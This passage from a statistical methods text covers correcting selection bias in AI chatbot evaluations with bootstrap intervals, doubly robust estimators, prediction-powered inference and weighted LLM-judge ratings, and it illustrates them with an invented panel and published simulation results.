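With many shared variables or a boosted model, it is easier to estimate the uncertainty by replication than by formula. The most common version is the bootstrap, which uses random draws from the data to imitate new samples:

1. Draw 2,000 members from the panel at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 users from the reference sample in the same way.
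3. Fit the participation model again to the two new samples and calculate new pseudo-weights, including any trimming.
4. Calculate the weighted failure rate.
5. Repeat all of this several hundred times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error.

One replicate might have 620 light users with 58 failures, 1,380 heavy users with 352 failures, and a reference sample that is 31.5% heavy. Its estimate would be 14.4%. If the evaluator skipped the third step and kept the old weights, the reference sample's variation would not affect the results.

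If the reference sample consists of individually selected users, the evaluator can resample them with simple random draws. If the survey selected clusters, such as whole neighbourhoods, the evaluator should resample clusters. Liu and colleagues draw one fewer cluster from each part of the survey than that part contains, then scale up the weights to compensate.

Elliot tested the effect of re-estimating the weights with the jackknife, a related method that leaves out part of the data at a time. In his simulation of injury risk under a good participation model, 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time with fixed weights and 97% with re-estimated weights. Some of that difference could be chance, since he ran only 200 simulations. Under a badly specified model, re-estimation raised coverage from 60% to 85% by widening the intervals, but the estimate was just as biased.

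Bootstrap intervals are often slightly too wide. Liu and colleagues found that the bootstrap overstated the variance of their boosted estimates by 15% to 29%, which makes an interval about 7% to 14% wider. *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* also reports overestimates of variance, even though its bootstrap refitted the weights for each resample.

Small groups cause a more serious problem. If only three panel members belong to a group, about 5% of the bootstrap panels will contain none of them, and in those panels the model can't estimate the group's participation properly. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) warns that the standard bootstrap can fail in such conditions. *Diagnostics-guided variance-inflated Fay-Herriot estimation from non-probability samples* (2026) instead multiplies each person's contribution by a random positive number with a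 mean and variance of 1, then refits the participation model. This keeps everyone in every refit, but a group of three still provides very little information.

Formulas can also be unreliable when samples are small. In simulations by Beresovsky and colleagues with 100 volunteers and a reference sample of 1,000, nominal 95% intervals covered the true mean only 88% to 91% of the time. With 1,000 volunteers and a reference sample of 100, coverage was 95% to 96%, but the average estimated standard error for Chen, Li and Wu's method was infinite when overlap was low.

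### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals assume that the participation model is right and participation is ignorable, so they measure sampling error but not bias from hidden selection. In the earlier example, where light users join more readily after a bad experience, the weighted estimate is 18% and the interval runs from 15.9% to 20.1%, which excludes the true value of 14.5%. A panel of 20,000 would narrow the interval to between 17.3% and 18.7%.

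### Several conversations per user

Conversations from the same user tend to resemble each other, so scoring several per user gives less information than scoring the same number from different users. If an evaluator scores $m$ conversations per user and the correlation between the scores of two conversations from the same user is $\rho$, the panel's part of the variance is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all the conversations were independent.

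Suppose the evaluator scores five conversations from the past year for each of 2,000 panel members, and scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.2 within both groups. Treating the 10,000 conversations as independent gives a standard error of 0.47 points, but the correct figure is 0.60. An unlimited number of conversations from these 2,000 people would provide no more information than one conversation from each of 10,000 people.

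When bootstrapping, the evaluator should resample users and keep all of each user's conversations together. If colleagues joined as a team, the evaluator should resample whole teams.

Repeated runs of a model need the same treatment. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the evaluator runs each prompt $R$ times, the variance of one prompt's average result is

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{R}.$$

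Running each prompt more than once reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the model's randomness. If some prompts always fail and the others never do, running each one ten times adds no information. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, ten runs of one prompt are as informative as single runs of ten prompts. Real prompts presumably fall between these extremes. An evaluator who scores real conversations needs no extra runs, because the variation between conversations already includes the model's randomness.

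### Weighting pairwise votes

A Bradley-Terry model turns votes between two answers, like those on Chatbot Arena, into a score $\theta$ for each AI model, such that the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a}+e^{\theta_b}}.$$

To weight the votes, the evaluator chooses the scores that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} w_u \log P(\text{winner beats loser}),$$

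where $w_u$ is the pseudo-weight of the user who voted.

Suppose each member of the invented panel votes once between models A and B, and 60% of light users but 40% of heavy users prefer A. A wins 46% of the unweighted votes and 54% of the weighted votes, so weighting reverses the ranking. The score gap, $\theta_A-\theta_B$, changes from −0.16 to 0.16. The standard error of A's weighted share is about 1.5 points, and A would lead in more than 99% of bootstrap samples.

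The number of votes each user casts also affects the estimate. If heavy users vote ten times each and every vote carries the user's full weight, A's share falls to 44%. To count each user equally, the evaluator has to divide each user's weight by the number of votes they cast.

Software can also report far too small a standard error if it treats weights as repeat counts. A light user's weight of 1,167 would count as 1,167 separate votes, and the standard error would be 0.05 points instead of 1.5. Resampling users, each with all their votes, avoids this mistake.

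A Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single score, even when groups of users disagree. If light and heavy users also see different pairings, the combined ranking can depend on who compared which models. Showing every user randomly chosen pairs reduces this problem.

### Rare failures

Suppose a serious failure occurs in about one conversation in a thousand, and the invented panel contains two cases. The weighted rate is 0.04% if both come from heavy users and 0.23%, more than five times as high, if both come from light users. A panel of 2,000 is too small to show which figure is closer to the true rate.

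If the panel has no failures, the estimate and every bootstrap sample are zero, so the interval has no width. For a simple random sample of $n$ users with no failures, the upper 95% limit is about $3/n$. Many methods for survey data replace $n$ with an adjusted sample size, according to *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (2026). The effective size of 1,135 gives a limit of 0.26%. But if only light users experience the failure, only the panel's 600 light users are relevant, and the limit for the whole population is 0.7 × 3/600, or 0.35%.

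*Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* offers another solution by adding "phantom" observations with a chosen failure rate and total weight before calculating the variance. This gives an interval of nonzero width, but when there are very few real failures, the interval depends heavily on the chosen rate and weight.

Ordinary intervals also tend to miss on the low side, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the failure rate. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with a correct participation model, the usual 95% interval was entirely below the true rate 7.9% of the time and entirely above it only 1.0% of the time. A sample that happens to contain few failures produces both a low estimate and a short interval. Pseudo empirical likelihood with a bootstrap reduced the share of intervals below the true rate to about 5%, still twice the intended 2.5%. For rare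 failures, an evaluator should therefore publish the number of cases and their individual weights alongside the estimated rate.

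## Adding a model of the outcome

A weighted failure rate depends entirely on the participation model. If that model is too simple, as in the earlier example with a single slope for usage, the estimate can be off by a percentage point or two even when the panel contains every kind of user. An evaluator can guard against this by also modelling the outcome.

### Predictions plus their average error

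The doubly robust estimator, mentioned earlier, averages the outcome model's predictions over the reference sample and adds the weighted average of its errors on the panel:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{reference}} d_i\,m_i}{\sum_{\text{reference}} d_i} + \frac{\sum_{\text{panel}} w_i\,(y_i - m_i)}{\sum_{\text{panel}} w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the predicted failure rate for user $i$, $d_i$ is a reference member's design weight and $w_i$ is a panel member's pseudo-weight.

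Suppose the evaluator of the invented chatbot uses an outcome model that ignores usage and predicts the panel's raw rate, 20.5%, for everyone. The first part of the formula is then 20.5%. The model's predictions are 10.5 points too high for light users and 4.5 points too low for heavy users. With correct weights, the average error (actual minus predicted) is 0.7 × (−10.5) + 0.3 × 4.5, or −6 points, so the estimate falls to 14.5%.

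Now suppose the outcome model is right (10% and 25%) but the evaluator gives every panel member the same weight. The first part is 14.5%. The errors average zero within each group, so the second part is zero even if the weights put the groups in the wrong proportions.

Statisticians working on missing data developed estimators of this kind in the 1990s. Chen, Li and Wu adapted them to a volunteer sample paired with a reference sample in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018; journal version 2020).

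### Why one correct model is enough

Let $\pi_i$ be the true participation probability of user $i$, $\hat\pi_i$ the estimated one, and $p_i$ the true failure rate among users like $i$. The user joins with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts with weight $1/\hat\pi_i$, so the user's average contribution to the estimate is

$$m_i + \frac{\pi_i}{\hat\pi_i}\,(p_i - m_i).$$

Subtracting the true value $p_i$ leaves the error:

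$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi_i}{\hat\pi_i}\right)(m_i - p_i).$$

The first bracket is zero if the participation model is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. The estimator is therefore consistent if either model is right, meaning that it approaches the true value as the samples grow. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) gives the result in this form. The derivation uses the same $p_i$ for people who join and people who don't, so it assumes ignorable participation.

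If both models are wrong, their errors multiply. With two groups, heavy and light users, the error in the estimate is the error in the weighted share of heavy users times the error in the predicted difference in outcomes between the two groups.

| Heavy users after weighting (true share 30%) | Predicted failure rates, light and heavy (true rates 10% and 25%) | Weighting alone | Outcome model alone | Both combined |
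|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.5% and 20.5% | 14.5% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| 70% | 10% and 25% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 40% | 15% and 25% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 25% and 10% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| 70% | 20.5% and 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

In the third row, both models are moderately wrong, and the combined estimate is better than the estimate from either one alone. In the fourth row, the outcome model reverses the pattern, perhaps because the evaluator took the model from a different product, and the combined estimate is worse than the estimate from weighting alone.

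Chen, Li and Wu tested the doubly robust estimator on an artificial population of 20,000 with four shared variables, a panel of 500 and a reference sample of 1,000. The raw panel mean was about 28% too high. When they omitted one important variable from the participation model, the weighted mean was still 24.5% too high. Omitting it from the outcome model caused a similar error in the prediction-only estimate. The doubly robust estimate stayed within 0.2% of the truth in both cases. They didn't test omitting the variable from both models, which is the more likely mistake because an evaluator who never recorded a variable can't use it in either model.

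Tigre and Souto ran simulations in which both models were wrong. The bias ranged from 0.06 to 0.27 on the outcome's scale, compared with less than 0.03 when at least one model was right. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 0.1% and 81% of the time.

Having one correct model doesn't guarantee correct intervals either. In the same simulations, coverage was 88% to 94% when only the outcome model was correct, and over 99% when only the participation model was correct. The usual variance formula assumes a correct participation model, and Chen, Li and Wu found that the intervals are too short when that model is wrong. They recommend a method by Kim and Haziza that fits the two models jointly and improves coverage.

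Close agreement between weighting, prediction and the combined estimate can be misleading. Chen, Li and Wu applied all three to 9,301 people from nine opt-in samples that the Pew Research Center had collected, using basic variables such as age, education and employment. The three sets of estimates were very close because all three methods lacked the same information. When the researchers added further variables, including volunteer work, from one of their two reference surveys, the estimated shares of people active in school groups and service organisations fell significantly.

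Very large pseudo-weights remain a problem, because one badly predicted panel member with a huge weight can shift the whole correction. *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan, 2022) avoids this by using the estimated participation probability as a predictor in the outcome model instead of weighting the errors. If participation is ignorable, people with the same participation probability have the same average outcome whether or not they joined. An outcome model that fits this probability flexibly is therefore right on average, even if the rest of the model is wrong. For the invented chatbot, a model given only a user's chance of joining, either 1 in 1,167 or 1 in 214, would correctly predict failure rates of 10% and 25% respectively.

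### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator who has conversations as well as background variables can predict outcomes much better. A second language model can act as an automated judge that reads each conversation and marks whether it is a failure. The judge is cheap enough to run on a very large number of conversations, but it makes mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference corrects cheap automated scores on many units with human labels on a few. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). If $f$ is the judge's score, $N$ the number of conversations with only a score, and $n$ the number with a human label $y$ too, the estimate is

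$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the invented company runs a judge on one conversation from each of its million users. The judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 8% of good conversations, so it flags 19.9% of conversations overall. People then label 500 of the conversations, drawn at random, and find that the judge's rate is, on average, 5.4 points too high. Subtracting this error gives an estimated failure rate of 14.5%. The estimate is as precise as one from about 775 labels without the judge, because the judge's errors vary less than the failures themselves.

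*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this formula is algebraically the same as a difference estimator that survey statisticians have had since 1976, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* acknowledges the connection. Mozer also matches PPI++ to the generalized regression estimator of survey sampling. PPI++ is a later version that adjusts how much the estimate relies on the automated scores. The original formula is also the doubly robust estimator with the judge as the outcome model and equal weights for all labelled units. If the labelled units come from a probability sample with unequal chances of selection, the analyst can use the design weights instead of equal weights, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does.

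Equal weights are a mistake when the labelled units are self-selected. Suppose a different judge flags 12% of light users' conversations and 15% of heavy users', because it misses many failures on hard tasks, for an average of 12.9% over all users. Its rate is 2 points too high for light users and 10 points too low for heavy users, so the correction should be 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 10, or 1.6 points. But heavy users make up 70% of the invented panel, so the unweighted correction is 6.4 points and the estimate is 19.3%, little better than the panel's raw 20.5%. If the judge's error were the same for both groups, any mix of volunteers would give the right correction.

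A correction that is right overall can also be wrong for each group. Adding 1.6 points to this judge's rates gives 13.6% for light users and 16.6% for heavy users, so the estimate for light users is further from the truth than before. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which a population-wide PPI++ correction increased the bias for women by 58.5%.

The basic formula requires the labelled people to resemble the target population, but the original paper also covers certain kinds of difference between the two. Tigre and Souto overstate the requirement when they write that it applies to all such methods.

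### Combining an automated judge with weights

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) use an LLM judge and also correct for who took part. They estimate the average rating that a target population would give to a set of AI responses (for helpfulness or safety, for example). Their human ratings come from a source sample in which both the raters and the responses may be unrepresentative of the target, and some raters don't finish.

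The covariates describe the rater (age, gender, race and education) and the content (the user's message and the AI's reply). For each pair of rater and content, a language model receives the rater's characteristics and predicts the rating such a person would give. A separate model then predicts the human rating from the covariates and this automated rating. If the automated ratings are poor, the second model can learn to give them less weight, so the estimate becomes less precise but not necessarily biased.

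The weights have to correct for two kinds of selection. First, the source and target populations differ, so the researchers define a ratio $\omega$, which is how common each kind of rater and content is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. Second, some raters don't finish, and $\pi$ is the probability that a rater does. The correct weight is $\omega/\pi$ for completed ratings and zero for the rest.

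The researchers also use cross-fitting. They split the source data into five parts and predict the ratings in each part with models trained without them. Otherwise a flexible model could partly memorise the ratings, and its errors would look too small. Tigre and Souto cite an example in which reusing the same data cut interval coverage from 90% to 47%.

### Why text makes weights unstable

A text has far more features than a survey form, and many small differences between the panel and the population can add up to a large one. If a yes/no feature is present in 50% of the panel's conversations and 60% of the population's, correcting for it means multiplying a conversation's weight by 1.2 if the feature is present and by 0.8 if it is absent. This reduces the effective sample size by about 4%. Correcting for 15 such features, all independent, reduces the effective size of a panel of 2,000 to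 about 1,110. Correcting for 100 reduces it to about 40, even if every weight is exactly right.

The weights also become harder to estimate. A program given the full text may identify almost perfectly which conversations came from the panel, which pushes the odds behind the pseudo-weights toward zero or infinity. Estimating $\omega$ and $\pi$ separately makes this worse, because dividing one by the other compounds their errors. If the estimate of $\pi$ is 2% when the true value is 4%, the weight doubles.

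Guerdan and colleagues respond in two ways. They convert each exchange into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compress the list to 15 numbers. They also estimate the whole ratio $\beta = \omega/\pi$ directly, by training a small neural network to minimise what they call a Riesz loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[C\,\beta^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\beta]$$

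Here $C$ is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. To see why this works, suppose one kind of unit makes up a share $s$ of the source and $t$ of the target, and a fraction $c$ of its ratings are complete. Its part of the loss is $sc\beta^2 - 2t\beta$, which is smallest at $\beta = t/(sc)$, the correct weight. If all ratings on the invented panel are complete, this gives weights of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for light users and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for heavy users. Their ratio is 5.44, the same as for the earlier pseudo-weights. The network never has to divide one estimate by another.

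### Tests on three datasets

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the right answer and could control the amount of selection. The first dataset was fully synthetic, with five yes/no covariates and 2,500 units each in the source and target samples.

The second used 1,000 conversations from PRISM, the recruited panel described earlier. The source conversations were on controversial topics, and the target conversations could be on any topic. The ratings measured helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 100.

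The third used 300 conversations from DICES, a collection of safety ratings of AI conversations. Each conversation had 25 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 4. The source contained conversations with a single type of harm, and the target contained more complex conversations with several types. In both PRISM and DICES, the source raters had the demographic mix of the DICES raters, and the target raters had that of the US census.

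The researchers varied the difference between source and target, the dropout rate and the quality of the automated ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives averages over all settings. "Error", which the paper calls bias, is the average distance from the true mean rating.

| Estimator | Synthetic: error | Coverage | PRISM: error | Coverage | DICES: error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
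| Raw mean of human ratings | 0.73 | 6% | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0.48 | 0% | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Judge alone | 0.37 | 0% | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.06 | 44% | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| PPI++ | 0.69 | 3% | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI (PPI with recalibrated scores) | 0.10 | 56% | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, $\omega$ and $\pi$ estimated separately | 0.07 | 85% | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
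| Doubly robust, ratio estimated directly | 0.03 | 100% | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The last method had the smallest error and the best coverage on all three datasets. It removed about two thirds of the raw mean's error on PRISM and about four fifths on DICES. Estimating the ratio directly mattered most on DICES, where it raised coverage from 32% to 86%. Coverage improved partly because the errors were smaller and partly because the intervals were wider, averaging 1.68 points on PRISM compared with 1.01 for PPI++.

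### How far the results carry over

The 25-point error for weighting alone probably comes from the estimator's denominator, so it isn't strong evidence against pseudo-weights. According to the appendix, the estimator divides the weighted total by the number of source units, not by the sum of the weights. If the weights add up to 30% less than they should and the average rating is 80, the estimate is 24 points too low, even if the relative sizes of the weights are perfect. The raw mean of the same ratings was off by only 1.30 points, so dividing by the sum of the weights would be unlikely to give a 25-point error. The comparison doesn't include that version of the estimator, which did better in Chen, Li and Wu's simulations. The doubly robust estimator also divides by the number of units, but its weights multiply prediction errors that are mostly close to zero, so an error in the sum of the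 weights has much less effect.

The PRISM test also involved no human ratings. The researchers had GPT-5 simulate raters with various characteristics and treated its ratings as the human ones. They then added a controlled amount of error to these ratings to produce the "automated" ones. The test therefore shows that the statistics work when a judge has a given accuracy, but not whether any judge is that accurate.

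DICES is better evidence because its ratings came from people. The researchers also tried four real judges on it, including GPT-5, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, and GPT-4o mini, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.23. Coverage was higher with the more accurate judges, and the doubly robust method had markedly better coverage than RePPI with all four.

In both tests, the researchers made the source differ from the target by changing the mix of conversations and rater demographics, and they gave the estimator a description of both. Real volunteers may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, and double robustness does not protect against those differences. Dropout was slightly more realistic, since on DICES it depended on how well raters said they had understood the task. Most of the difference on DICES came from the content of the conversations, so the results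 are better evidence about correcting the mix of conversations than the mix of people.

The reported coverage may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the weaker of two model sizes partly to improve coverage. An evaluator who doesn't know the true answer can't measure coverage, and so can't use it to choose a model size.

Tigre and Souto ran a similar test with real human answers and model predictions. Their data covered 2,286 people from an American election survey and 2,058 from a consumer study, with a language model's prediction of each person's answers. They then hid some of the human answers. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded variables, the doubly robust estimates had almost no bias and coverage was 95% to 97%. The selection was again artificial, and the recorded variables were available for everyone, including people whose answers were hidden.

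An outside evaluator's main obstacle is access to the target population's conversations. The first part of the formula requires a prediction for every reference unit, and the judge needs the conversation to make one. A survey like Pew's records how often people use chatbots but not what they type, so an outsider using such a survey can predict failures only from background variables. A company could run the judge on a random sample of its users' conversations without any employee reading them, and use the volunteers' human labels to correct the scores.

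## Testing for selection that the weights miss

The doubly robust estimator can tolerate an error in either the weighting model or the prediction model, but both models assume ignorable participation. If people join a panel because the chatbot failed them, the weights and the predictions will both be wrong. The evaluator's data allow good tests of several other assumptions, but passing those tests does not show that participation is ignorable.

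### Balance, overlap and extreme weights

After weighting, the panel should match the reference sample on every shared variable. Analysts often measure the remaining gap as a standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between the two averages by the variable's typical spread:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar x_{\text{panel}} - \bar x_{\text{reference}}}{\sqrt{(s^2_{\text{panel}} + s^2_{\text{reference}})/2}}$$

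Here $s^2$ is the variance in each sample. For heavy use in the invented panel, the difference is 0.87 before weighting and zero afterwards. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) treat values below 0.1 as negligible in *proxymate*. Their software package also compares whole distributions, because two samples with the same average can still differ. Some weighting methods force the panel to match the reference sample on the variables in the model, so a variable that the evaluator recorded but left out of the model is a harder test.

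The evaluator should also check overlap, meaning whether the panel contains people like each member of the reference sample. People whose kind is rare on the panel get very large weights. Darmon and colleagues look for such weights using the effective sample size and the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. When the gap is too severe for weighting, they recommend labelling more of the missing cases, making a claim about a narrower population, or running a sensitivity analysis. The gap was this severe in one of their case studies, which compared a scam classifier with human labels.

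### A panel that attracts failures

In an earlier example, panel members were twice as likely to submit a failed conversation as a successful one. The arithmetic is the same if a failed conversation instead makes users twice as likely to join the panel. With 600 light and 1,400 heavy users, the panel's failure rates are again 18.2% for light users and 40% for heavy users. The raw rate is 33.5%, and weighting lowers it only to 24.7%.

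| Invented panel | Ignorable participation | Failures twice as likely to join |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users before weighting | 70% | 70% |
| Heavy users after weighting | 30% | 30% |
| SMD after weighting | 0 | 0 |
| Largest weight divided by smallest | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Effective sample size from the weights | 1,135 | 1,135 |
| Weighted failure rate | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| True failure rate | 14.5% | 14.5% |

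Every check gives the same result for both panels because the checks use only the shared variables and the weights. The 95% interval for the second panel is 22.4% to 27.1%.

### Two explanations with the same fit

A more elaborate model can't settle the matter either. Perhaps the chatbot fails 10% of light users, and 1 in 642 of those it failed joined the panel, compared with 1 in 1,283 of the others. Or perhaps it fails 18.2% of light users, and 1 in 1,167 joined whether or not it failed them. Both explanations predict 109 failures and 491 successes on the panel, and 699,400 light users who stayed away, so no statistical test can distinguish between them.

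Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this problem is general. They take any fitted model in which participation depends on unobserved outcomes and split it into a part that describes the observed data and a part that predicts the missing outcomes. They keep the first part and replace the second with the model's predictions for similar people, whether or not those people's outcomes are missing. The new model has ignorable participation and fits the observed data exactly as well as the old one. An analyst can still test for hidden selection within a particular family of models, but the result depends on that family being right, which the data can't establish.

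Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the point with a survey taken a month before Slovenia's vote on independence. Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they would vote or whether they favoured independence. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74% to 89% for the share who would turn out and vote yes. Some of these models fit the observed answers perfectly but gave widely different estimates for the missing ones. The ignorable counterparts of the perfectly fitting models all gave 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%.

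That supports assuming ignorability, at least for people who answer a survey but skip a question. It is much weaker evidence about people who never joined a panel. The Slovenian researchers also had most of the answers, so even the extreme assumptions gave limits of 69%, if every missing answer was a no, and 90%, if every one was a yes. For the invented chatbot, the same calculation gives limits of 0.07% and 99.87%, because 998,000 of the million users are not on the panel.

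### Meng's error identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the error of an unweighted average:

$$\bar y_{\text{panel}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population on the panel, $\sigma$ is the population standard deviation of the outcome, and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being on the panel (1 or 0) and the outcome. The invented panel that attracts failures has $f = 0.002$, $\sigma = 0.352$ and a raw error of 19 points, so $\rho$ is 0.024.

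Even a much smaller correlation does a lot of damage. Suppose 10,000 of the million users volunteer and the correlation is 0.005. The square root is 9.95, and the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.352, or 1.75 points. A simple random sample with the same typical error would have a size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.000025} \approx 404.$$

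The 10,000 volunteers therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random users, although a standard formula would give them a margin of error of only 0.7 points. This correlation would arise if 1.12% of the users with a failed conversation joined, compared with 0.98% of the others. Few evaluators would notice such a difference. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that the effective sample size calculated from the weights doesn't reveal it, because that formula measures only how uneven the weights are.

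Researchers can calculate the correlation for election polls because the true result becomes known. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) puts it at about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump in 2016. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) calculated that a correlation of this size would make a huge sample only as informative as a random sample of about 400 voters, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found reductions of more than 99% in the biggest states for a poll on the 2024 presidential election.

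The identity also implies that, for a given correlation and panel size, the error grows with the population. With 10,000 volunteers from 100 million users, a correlation of 0.005 would mean an error of nearly 18 points. But that correlation would require much stronger selection, with users the system had failed 2.8 times as likely to join as others, instead of 1.14 times. If the ratio of joining rates stays the same, the bias doesn't depend on population size, so an evaluator may find the ratio easier to reason about than the correlation.

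For a weighted average, the error equals the population covariance between $r_i \tilde w_i$ and $y_i$, where $r_i$ is 1 for panel members and 0 for everyone else, and the weights $\tilde w_i$ are scaled so that $r_i \tilde w_i$ averages 1 over the population. In the invented panel, weighting on usage reduces this covariance from 0.19 to 0.10. The remaining 0.10 comes from differences between users who join and users who don't at the same level of usage.

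### Rejected answers in PRISM

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated this kind of selection with real ratings of AI answers. They treated the 68,371 rated responses in PRISM as the traffic of a deployed system, so they knew the true average rating in each of 63 categories. PRISM participants had repeatedly chosen one response over the alternatives, and they rated the chosen responses 81.7 out of 100 on average and the others 54.1.

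The researchers then drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to be selected as a rejected one, and analysed them as if they were random. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. The gap between the two average ratings implies that this selection lowers the overall average by nearly four points. According to Kawano, Li and Parker, the bias matches that of a typical opt-in web panel.

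Over 100 repetitions, larger samples narrowed the 95% intervals without reducing the bias, so coverage fell well below 95%. Prediction-powered inference didn't solve the problem, because the automated judge scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while the participants' ratings differed by about 28 points.

Weighting on age, country or frequency of use would not have helped much either, because the selection acted on responses within each person's conversations, and the same participants both chose and rejected responses. PRISM records which responses participants chose, so an analyst who knew how the selection worked could correct for it. Someone who collects voluntary feedback usually has no such record.

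### Quality estimates from thumbs up and down

Selection can be much stronger with feedback buttons. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language-model system with an apparent quality of 34% and a "recovered true quality" of 83%. If satisfaction alone explained the gap, dissatisfied users would have to leave feedback about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. Differences between topics could explain part of the gap.

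The 83% figure is poorly documented. Morandi and Viswanathan attribute it to Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. This is a defensive publication, which puts an invention on public record so that nobody else can patent it. The abstract claims "accurate, unbiased quality assessments" but contains no figures, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that the filing has no public, reproducible test. The 83% is a "recovered" value, so it seems to be the output of a correction and not an independent measurement. In Morandi and Viswanathan's own simulation, the filing's core method missed the true quality by 26 points.

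The model has three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate after a good answer and the response rate after a bad one. The data provide only two numbers for each topic, the amount of feedback and the share that is positive, so Morandi and Viswanathan add prior assumptions about how people use the buttons. They assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, with a wide margin around both figures.

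The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers with scores from GPT-4. They counted an answer as good if it scored 7 or more out of 10, which 62.5% of the answers did. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics, dropped the half or so that fitted none, and simulated feedback on the rest. The table shows the error of each estimate in percentage points. The topic weights correct for some topics attracting more feedback than others.

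| Highest possible ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Raw feedback | Weighted by topic | With assumptions about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The assumptions helped a great deal when dissatisfied users did respond more often. When they didn't, the method corrected for a bias that wasn't there and did worse than the raw feedback. The test was also favourable to the method, because the simulated response rates for satisfied users were spread evenly between 2% and 12%, which averages exactly the 7% that the method assumes. The 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the third setting, but they were typically 40 points wide.

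The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio. Suppose 5% of all interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. If dissatisfied users respond $\kappa$ times as often as satisfied ones and topics don't differ, the share of good answers is $\kappa/(\kappa+2)$. The method's central range for $\kappa$, from about 1.4 to 4.6, gives shares from 41% to 70%. To choose $\kappa$ from such counts, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest provisionally assuming that half of the answers are good. This gives $\kappa = 2$, which in turn implies that half of the answers are good. They argue that this isn't circular because the assumed margins are wide enough to cover other plausible values. The wide margins do make the interval better reflect the uncertainty, but the centre of the estimate still comes largely from the starting guess. For the cited deployment, the same calculation with a ratio of 2.5 gives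 a quality of 56%, well short of 83%.

The simulation also illustrates the result by Molenberghs and colleagues in practice. The model with assumed response rates and the core method from the filing predicted the feedback counts almost equally well, yet one missed the true quality by 8 points and the other by 26. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore advise against choosing a correction by how well it fits the feedback.

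### Checks that need new information

Detecting hidden selection requires information beyond the data used for the estimate, as Zhang (2019) warns in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*.

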